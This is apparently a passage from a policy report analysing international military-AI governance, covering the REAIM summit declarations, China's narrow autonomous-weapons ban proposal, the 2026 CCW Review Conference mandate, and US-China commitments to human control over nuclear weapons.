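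The texts changed most on testing. A government could keep its promise under the Blueprint by attending a meeting, but following Pathways would require it to rewrite its rules for buying equipment. Pathways also recommends giving soldiers structured training before they use a system in operations, and keeping records detailed enough for investigators to work out who was responsible for a mistaken strike.

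Pathways, the 2026 text, is more detailed on human responsibility than the Blueprint but omits the Blueprint's reference to human judgement and control over the use of force. It discusses human judgement mainly in connection with decision-support systems, which recommend actions to commanders. Pathways is therefore arguably looser than the Blueprint on weapons that select their own targets.

The Blueprint's nuclear clause required little of the countries that wrote it, because it repeats almost word for word a commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in August 2022. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reproduces that commitment. The clause was still the most specific sentence in any of the three texts, and the 2026 text omits it.

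Even the practical steps in Pathways are voluntary. The endorsing states "invite all stakeholders", themselves included, to take them "as applicable". They are to "promote" testing and "consider" risk assessments, and to share information only where this is consistent with national security. No state has to report what it has done. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, name three conditions that help a norm to spread: states must be willing to adopt it, others must be able to verify compliance, and somebody must be able to enforce it. The REAIM texts do well only on willingness, and states are willing partly because the texts leave out verification and enforcement. Sweijs and Romansky also warn of "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm for its reputation but doesn't change its behaviour.

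### What the Global Commission wanted

The Dutch government had announced a Global Commission of experts on military AI at the first summit. After 18 months of work, the commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. RSIS found two of the report's five core recommendations in Pathways: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.

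The governments left out the other three:

- a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise nuclear weapons;
- a permanent forum for dialogue on military AI;
- a central network of experts to help countries that lack their own.

Most governments would say they already follow the two recommendations they accepted. Each of the three they omitted would have created something new, and would have either limited nuclear powers or required money and staff. RSIS gives much the same reasons for the omissions, and notes that every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

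That explains why there is no treaty better than it explains why the sentence is missing. Britain and France endorsed Pathways, and they had helped write the wording reused in the Blueprint. If the drafters dropped the sentence to win over the United States or China, they failed, since neither country signed Pathways.

### How support fell

Published counts of signatories to the Call to Action differ partly because journalists and officials counted at different times. In 2023, Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported more than 60. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57, including the United States and China.

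Two days after the Seoul summit, the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) reported that 61 countries had endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States but not China. Roughly 30 attending governments had declined.

Waldersee reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit signed the declaration on the closing day. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The figures differ because states kept joining after the summit. Neither the United States nor China is on the ministry's list.

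The fairest comparison is between the 61 states counted just after Seoul and the 35 that signed in A Coruña. Even counting later signatures, support fell by 16 states, or about a quarter.

### Four explanations for the fall

Postponing the third summit, which the organisers had planned for the second half of 2025, probably didn't lose it many signatures, although RSIS suggests that the delay lost them momentum. Almost 17 months passed between the summits in Seoul and A Coruña, but nearly 19 had passed between those in The Hague and Seoul, and support grew over that longer gap. A postponement may still annoy diplomats more than a long interval they expected.

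Tension between the United States and Europe is a better-supported explanation. Several delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about the relationship had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS points to fears in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. If these worries had been decisive, America's NATO allies should have been the most reluctant to sign, yet 24 of the other 31 members are on the Spanish list. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing. All four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, but Finland and Norway also border Russia and did sign.

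The transatlantic dispute cannot explain the whole fall in endorsements. NATO has 32 members, so at least 29 of the Blueprint's 61 endorsers were outside the alliance, compared with 21 of the 45 in 2026. Countries outside NATO therefore account for at least half of the fall, and the dispute should usually have mattered less to them.

The more demanding text probably put off some of them. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". The differences between the texts fit this account. However, about 30 governments in Seoul also declined the much milder Blueprint, so some had objections that softer wording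 would not have resolved.

Some governments may also have decided that the United Nations was now handling the subject. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, asking the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI and write a report. A year later it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, calling a three-day meeting in Geneva to discuss that report. RSIS rejects this explanation as misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. But other governments may still have treated the UN talks as a substitute. A foreign ministry with two or three people working on arms control could support those talks, which every state can join, and reasonably skip a separate text.

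The UN vote also shows that states support a discussion much more readily than a list of recommendations. Two months before the A Coruña summit, nearly four times as many states voted for more talks as later endorsed Pathways.

### What the Geneva exchange produced

At the Geneva meeting from 15 to 17 June 2026, participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they reached no consensus on any of these, and that Russia opposed all binding measures. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful.

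The meeting, which the United States did not attend, produced no agreed rules, but its mandate was only to let states share their views. Most states favoured a permanent UN process, and many suggested a working group open to every member state, according to Just Security. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus, which would let any country block a result. It proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission, which American objections had kept from meeting formally that year.

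The General Assembly's members have kept military AI on their agenda. The UN has again adopted the Dutch and Korean resolution, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), published on the South Korean government's website in November 2026.

### Did any endorser change its policy?

No government seems to have publicly credited REAIM with a change in how its armed forces buy, test or use AI. This doesn't prove that the summits had no influence, because defence ministries rarely explain where an internal rule came from, and Pathways, the only text with much practical detail, is less than a year old.

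There is better evidence that the summits changed who takes part in the discussion. Kenya hosted consultations for African countries in 2024 and 2025, helped run the Seoul summit, endorsed Pathways and will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. UNIDIR (2026) credits the regional consultations with making an international debate relevant to national governments. UNIDIR has an interest in this conclusion because it organised those consultations and advised the summits' hosts, but Kenya's growing role supports the claim. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) collects national policies and practices from the 2025 consultations. The collection makes it easier for governments to copy one another, but it cannot by itself show that a government adopted a policy because of REAIM.

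The larger endorsers' conduct is less encouraging. Britain endorsed all three texts. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that its new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. Expanding military AI doesn't breach any of the texts, which all welcome its benefits. The United States endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint, but neither endorsement visibly restrained the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which prioritized speed.

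A new rule that cites a REAIM text and stops an army from doing something it had planned would be persuasive evidence of the summits' influence. A strategy paper that repeats the summits' language would be much weaker evidence, because a ministry can write one without changing anything else.

### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

Neither power appears to have given a public reason for refusing to endorse Pathways. One hopeful interpretation is that the text finally contained real obligations and officials refused because of them, since governments readily sign empty statements. The timing of the American refusal fits this interpretation well. Less than four weeks earlier, the Pentagon had set its 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, which would be hard to combine with structured training and thorough testing for defined uses.

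But the text is voluntary and nobody checks compliance, so a government that cared about being seen as a leader could have signed and carried on as before. In the worked example, an insincere state signs for even a little prestige if it is very unlikely to be caught. The United States still refused, which suggests that its leaders placed very little value on this kind of recognition, unless they worried that critics at home or abroad would quote the text against them.

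Other American decisions point to a loss of interest. The United States co-sponsored the draft of resolution 79/239 in 2024. A year later it opposed the next one (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), arguing that deciding the future of AI at the UN violated national sovereignty. It then missed the Geneva exchange, although attending would have committed it to nothing. It also stopped work on its own Political Declaration after the change of administration in 2025 (Harjani, 2026, *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*). Fear of strict obligations cannot explain all of this. Leadership had probably lost so much value that even the slight burden of Pathways outweighed it. However, Washington has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI, according to Just Security.

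China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but declined to endorse the texts from Seoul and A Coruña. The nuclear clause might explain its refusal in Seoul, but not in A Coruña, where the text no longer included it. China had already recommended working through the UN in 2023, and it has since voted for resolution 80/58 and attended the Geneva exchange. It apparently still wants to lead, but in an institution where it has more influence than at a summit run by American allies. This has required little sacrifice so far, because the UN talks have produced no limits that China would have to accept.

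The Netherlands and South Korea have kept the summits going without either power, and Harjani thinks they and other middle powers can continue to do so. He wants the Nairobi meeting to move away from producing another document and suggests working groups to write guidelines on specific problems. A government that joined one would have to send experts and explain its own practices, which would reveal more about its intentions than another signature.

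## China's proposals and the autonomous weapons talks

China declined to endorse the last two summit texts, but it has made its own AI proposals almost every year since 2021. It has also stayed in the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, where governments could turn their statements into law. In November 2026 those governments had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

### What China has asked for and what it has promised

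| Proposal | What China asks of states | What China itself undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper on military AI, December 2021 | Prudence, above all from major powers; respect for the laws of war; human control over weapons | To follow the same principles; it gives up no weapon and offers no inspection |
| Position paper on AI ethics, November 2022 | Ethics rules, risk assessment and clear responsibility for AI | Little beyond what it already describes as its own practice |
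| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Respect for sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, testing according to risk, prudence in military use | To follow the same principles |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Cooperation on infrastructure, data, standards, safety and training | Help for developing countries; nothing on weapons |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, proposed July 2025 | Membership of a new international body | To host it, with Shanghai as the likely seat |

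The 2021 paper deals most directly with war. Li Song, then China's arms control envoy, presented it to a UN weapons conference and said that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. A country still trying to catch up with the United States can renounce absolute superiority without giving up anything it has. A breach would also be almost impossible to show, because nobody could say when an army's superiority had become absolute. The American Political Declaration is vague too, but at least lists practices, such as testing each system for defined uses, that a defence ministry either has or lacks.

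China's civilian proposals include offers of help, which are easier to check than promises of restraint because recipients know whether the help arrived. These offers have been popular. Wong and Fedasiuk write that China has gained diplomatic ground in developing countries by talking about "development-centric" AI and inclusiveness, and they list a 2024 plan for building AI skills abroad among its initiatives. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the same subject without a vote. More than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

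That resolution concerned civilian AI, and a government can welcome training from China without believing China's promises about weapons. *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also describes a general appeal to obey the laws of war, which China launched in 2024 with Brazil, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the Red Cross. But that initiative concerned compliance with existing law.

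Many developing countries want stricter rules on autonomous weapons than China does. In 2023, fourteen states, nine of them Latin American, proposed a treaty text that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and would regulate the rest. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the Geneva talks to finish their draft elements in time for the 2026 conference. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Developing countries must have cast most of those 156 votes, so China's popularity as a partner in civilian AI had not led them to share its caution about a treaty.

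### A ban that hardly any weapon would meet

At the Geneva talks in April 2018, China said it wanted a short treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. None of the other permanent members of the UN Security Council supported a ban. But China's ban would have covered only use, so armies could have kept developing and building the weapons.

China also defined the weapons by five features, which it repeated in a 2022 working paper. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the ban applies only to weapons with all five. A useful weapon could therefore fall outside the ban by lacking any one of them.

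| Feature a banned weapon must have | An example of how a weapon could escape the ban |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | It disables equipment without killing anyone |
| Nobody can intervene while it carries out its task | An operator can change its orders in flight |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | It accepts a command to abort |
| Its effects are indiscriminate | It can aim at a particular kind of target |
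| It evolves in ways people do not control | Its software stays the same during the mission |

China's proposed ban would not cover a drone that finds and attacks vehicles without human approval if the drone accepted an abort command, even if no operator ever sent one.

The fourth feature, indiscriminate effect, makes the ban even narrower. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so every weapon that met China's definition was illegal before China proposed to ban it. Commanders also have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that changes in ways they do not control, so China probably did not want the weapons it was offering to give up.

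A narrow ban might still have been a worthwhile first step. China also accepts that states should regulate the weapons outside the ban by requiring "appropriate" human involvement. The Pentagon's directive uses the same flexible word, and Mako thinks the Chinese version is closer to having a person supervise the weapon than to having one approve each attack. Despite their rivalry, the two governments want rules that would leave them similar freedom.

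China's later conduct has kept the ban narrow. Mako finds the five features unchanged in China's contributions through 2025. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, China joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the description of autonomous weapons include the word "lethal", which most states wanted to delete. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". Mako explains that this means after governments have agreed on definitions and scope. Because China can withhold its own agreement on these, it has some control over when the conditions are met.

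Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether China was following its own rules. A treaty requires China to check that new weapons are lawful, but Mako writes that it reveals very little about how it does this. He adds that other major powers are similarly secretive.

### How one government can stop the talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework to which governments add binding protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as lasers designed to blind people. It has five protocols, the newest from 2003. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since the convention's members set it up in 2016.

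The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. The rule also applies to procedure, so a government can delay a meeting before any discussion of weapons begins. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that reports on the talks, thought it unsurprising that the members struggled to find a chair for the 2026 conference, given how often states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate.

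A reasonable argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. A treaty they reject will not restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. India and South Korea both gave this reason in September 2026 for keeping the talks under the convention. But consensus also lets a government demand weaker wording in return for not objecting, or publicly praise a proposal it privately dislikes if it expects another government to block it.

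The experts' latest round of work began in 2024. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, they reached consensus on a set of elements for a future agreement. These include a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on who is accountable. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had reported the same day that agreement was in doubt.

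Negotiators reached agreement by cutting the text. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that American and Russian officials had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how people should exercise judgment and control in practice. That guidance was probably the most useful part of the text for judging whether an army was complying.

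### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide the next step. Support for a treaty had grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the talks to "advance to negotiations". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

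By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' count had reached 98 states. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than the description in Jurist, a legal news service, which reported 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government commits to less by being open to negotiations than by demanding them. Even if all 98 had firmly supported an instrument, at least 30 members would have remained outside the count, and a single objection was enough to block agreement.

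Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed Schialer's version early in the week. The wording then changed, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

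| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
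| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

Each change removed something a treaty would need. A protocol is legally binding, whereas an instrument could be a set of guidelines. Governments can elaborate a text without accepting, as they would in a negotiation, that they are bargaining over an agreement. Without the reference to prohibitions, the mandate no longer required the drafters to forbid anything.

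Russia objected most persistently. Diplomats had warned of a dispute over whether the European Union could speak, which *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026) described on the eve of the conference. Russia then held up the agenda on the first day. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia had explained its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September, saying that existing law was enough and that each state should decide for itself how people control these weapons.

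The American role is harder to determine. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both weakened the text, and Jurist reports that Washington preferred voluntary norms. But in Løvold's account of the last hours, only Russia rejects specific words. The United States may have been willing to accept the 2:00 version, or it may not have needed to object. Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter, so he has no motive to flatter either government.

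The conference ended just before five in the morning, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and that decision will also require consensus.

### The Swiss defence of the result

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni said the next phase would clarify which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states may keep but regulate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026).

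The wording partly supports him. The experts' old mandate only required them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", while the new one requires them to produce the instrument. If the conference had failed to agree on anything, the group would have had no mandate and the September text might have been forgotten.

The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states would be talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could see it positively or negatively.

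The two sides mostly disagree about what would have happened otherwise. If Russia would never have accepted more, Thöni got what he could. But the majority could have refused the weak text and negotiated a treaty somewhere else. Two more years of talks give hesitant governments a reason to put off such a treaty.

### What China did

In a brief statement in September, China welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention", and hoped that governments would reach a mutually acceptable mandate at the conference through "consensus-based negotiations". It was referring to negotiations over the mandate. Unlike Austria, South Africa and Switzerland at the same meeting, it did not say that the mandate should be to negotiate a treaty.

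In October, China was not among the five states that voted against moving to negotiations. In November, it joined the consensus on the final text, which needed every member's agreement to pass. Associated Press, Jurist and Løvold all name Russia and the United States as opponents of stronger wording, but none names China.

On this evidence, China behaved better than either. But the conference revealed little about its intentions, because Russia's objections spared China a difficult choice. China could have sincerely wanted a treaty and accepted the stronger drafts, only for Russia to reject them, or it could have wanted no treaty and stayed quiet while Russia took the blame. In either case, it would have ended up supporting the same final text.

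China's support for consensus slightly favors the view that its proposals are insincere. In a working paper for the convention's 2025 annual meeting, China (2025) urged members to uphold consensus and to balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate military needs. The consensus rule means China never has to accept a ban it dislikes. However, many governments that want a treaty also prefer to keep the talks under the convention, so this is only weak evidence.

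The next two years should make it clearer how credible China's support for a treaty is. China has said that governments must agree on definitions before they negotiate, and in September they agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, which China welcomed. That removes part of its stated reason for waiting. If China now accepted a ban on weapons with only two or three of the five features it has listed, it would be giving up systems that an army might actually want. If it asked for more work on definitions instead, its support would look much less credible.

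Some in China want the country to take a larger role. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, said in Beijing that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. In Geneva, though, smaller countries proposed the strongest rules, and neither China nor the United States sponsored them.

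### A path to binding rules or a substitute for them

American diplomats have a serious case for voluntary norms. They told the preparatory meeting that the experts still needed to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and when an army must review a system again after modifying it. A treaty written too early might ban harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. They suggested that governments could voluntarily describe how they apply the law to these weapons in the meantime. This would help the drafters and might also reassure rivals.

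Voluntary norms also have a better chance of including the countries that own the weapons. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, although countries broadly agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warning that talks on binding rules might become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Binding rules are also no easier to verify than voluntary ones.

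Some evidence suggests that voluntary texts can contribute to binding rules. In 2019 the convention's members affirmed eleven non-binding principles on autonomous weapons, and India told the September meeting that the new elements build on them and make them more concrete. If the elements become a protocol, part of its content will have come from the voluntary principles. The broader declarations on military AI seem to have contributed less. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align discussions of military AI with the talks on autonomous weapons.

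But governments can start negotiating before they settle the unfinished questions. France told the same meeting that experts still had to discuss testing, accountability and reviews of modified systems, which overlaps with the American list. It nevertheless thought the next mandate could be to negotiate, with governments resolving these points along the way. Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. A treaty could then require human control, while guidelines covered the details that change with the technology.

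The United States could have shown that it saw voluntary norms as a first step by saying what would justify the next step. In September it listed topics that needed more time but did not say when it would accept binding rules. It has also neglected the voluntary route, including its own Political Declaration. Its conduct suggests that it has lately offered voluntary norms mainly as a substitute for a treaty. China's promise to negotiate when conditions are mature has the same weakness, because it sets no date.

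Governments that want a treaty could now leave the convention and write one elsewhere. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group of experts, warned in March of a breakaway treaty, according to Le Poidevin. Campaigners and sympathetic governments created separate treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. South Africa and South Korea fear that rival forums would divide the effort. A separate treaty would bind few of the armies with the most advanced autonomous weapons, though it might make those weapons harder to export or use alongside allies.

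The landmine treaty also shows that governments can abandon a binding promise. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because they feel threatened by Russia. But they had to announce their withdrawal openly and wait before it took effect, whereas a government can stop following a voluntary norm on autonomous weapons without telling anyone.

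## Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made only one specific joint written promise about military AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise has outlasted a change of American president, but it covers only one step in a nuclear crisis, and neither government has a good way to check whether the other is keeping it.

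### From three governments to seven

In 2021 the American commission on AI and national security recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association. Britain said in June 2022 that it would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of how it used AI, and it encouraged other nuclear powers to say the same.

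France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for that August's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, so by their own account they were giving up nothing. In the same paper they told Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". The promise therefore also helped them present themselves as the responsible nuclear powers.

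On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, urged China and Russia to match the three governments' promise of human control over nuclear weapons (The Japan Times, 2024). Dean called the promise "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior", according to Fox News, and promoted the Political Declaration at the same briefing. In September, China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text, which repeated the three governments' wording.

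Two months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their agreement that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same phrase. Governments often publish different accounts of the same conversation, so the matching words are good evidence that both sides had agreed on them in advance.

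By July 2026 the Arms Control Association had listed such statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. The statements vary a good deal. India said that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, while Russia said only that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in this area.

Jake Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance Donald Trump's incoming administration would honour the agreement. The new administration later dropped much of Biden's diplomacy on military AI, but in May 2026 it repeated that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions "in all cases". Congress had already endorsed a version of the principle in a defence bill.

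### The wider promise reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had made a much broader agreement, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to a headline on *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how it would work.

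Bessent gave two descriptions of the agreement, one much stricter than the other. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that picks its own targets after launch, which the Pentagon's directive permits. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither country is likely to launch a major operation with no human involved, so this version would require almost nothing.

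He also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview argued that American companies had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. Ten days later the Pentagon issued its timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen agreement in writing. Until they do, nobody can say whether the new command's weapons would break the agreement.

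### Which steps the promise covers

A president who orders a nuclear strike relies on a chain of people and machines. Sensors indicate a launch, analysts judge whether it is real, staff prepare options, and crews carry out the order. On a plain reading, the 2022 promise covers more of this chain than the Lima statement does.

| Step | What AI might do | 2022 promise by three governments | 2024 promise by Biden and Xi |
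|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Identify missile launches in satellite data | Covered, as "informing" | Not covered |
| Advice | Rank the leader's options | Covered, as "informing" | Not covered |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Covered |
| Targeting | Match warheads to targets | Covered if critical to the decision or its execution | Probably not covered |
| Execution | Pass on the order and fire | Covered, as "executing" | Unclear |

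Neither promise bans AI from any of these steps. The 2022 wording requires people to stay in control of whatever the AI does, while the Lima wording requires human control only over the decision to use the weapons.

The difference matters because a mistake early in the chain could start a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a government could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep the Lima promise. A human leader would still make the final choice, though perhaps with bad information and only a few minutes to think.

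AI could fail at this job in ways that are hard to discover beforehand. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that there is little data for training such systems, so one that performs well in simulations may still misread a real event. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, for example to make the software ignore a particular threat. Operators under pressure may trust a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

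### How the nuclear powers voted on resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly voted on the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December 2025. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear forces, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this principle into practice, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they do so, as far as national security allows. The resolution approvingly cites the Lima statement and the earlier French and British promise.

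It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS reports several of their reasons:

- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems. China's reasoning was similar.
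- Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject at the General Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.
- Pakistan argued that the text left out other nuclear risks from AI, and overlooked how much states differ in the way they run these systems and what they disclose.

The Western objection is accurate, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament. An AI system might also catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. But the three governments had already promised human control over everything critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, so the resolution's main demand added little to that promise. The request to explain how they keep it was newer. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers opposed even a non-binding text because it could create expectations about their conduct. They were clearly more willing to state the principle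 than to let others judge how they apply it, though their votes don't prove that they intend to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

### Why agreement came here

American officials had publicly called on China to match the promise, and there is some evidence that this worked. A Lowy Institute commentary cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China. It adds that Beijing's official account of the Lima meeting did not mention the promise until the last sentence of its main part. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked whether China's position had changed since Seoul. Sullivan replied that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at their summit a year earlier, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps".

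However, public pressure alone had failed for more than two years. China refused in Seoul, in front of dozens of governments, but agreed to a narrower promise in a bilateral meeting. China could present the Lima statement as an understanding between equals, which would have been harder with a text that three Western governments had written. The private bargaining and the change of wording probably mattered as much as the public appeals.

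Both countries also have an interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that China warned in 2021 that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Sullivan saw a long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI were unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. That shared interest probably explains why they chose nuclear weapons as the subject, but it explains the content less well. Governments mainly worried about an accident would have wanted to cover early warning too, and they would have started to work out the details. In July 2026, however, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice or enforcing it.

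The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the governments gave up little by making the promise. Sullivan said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, and few leaders would want to give a machine that power. The governments left out the uses of AI that their armed forces might want, and when the General Assembly asked for more, none of them went further. This does not explain the timing, though, because the promise would have been just as easy to make in 2022. American pressure and Biden's last meeting with Xi as president more likely explain the timing.

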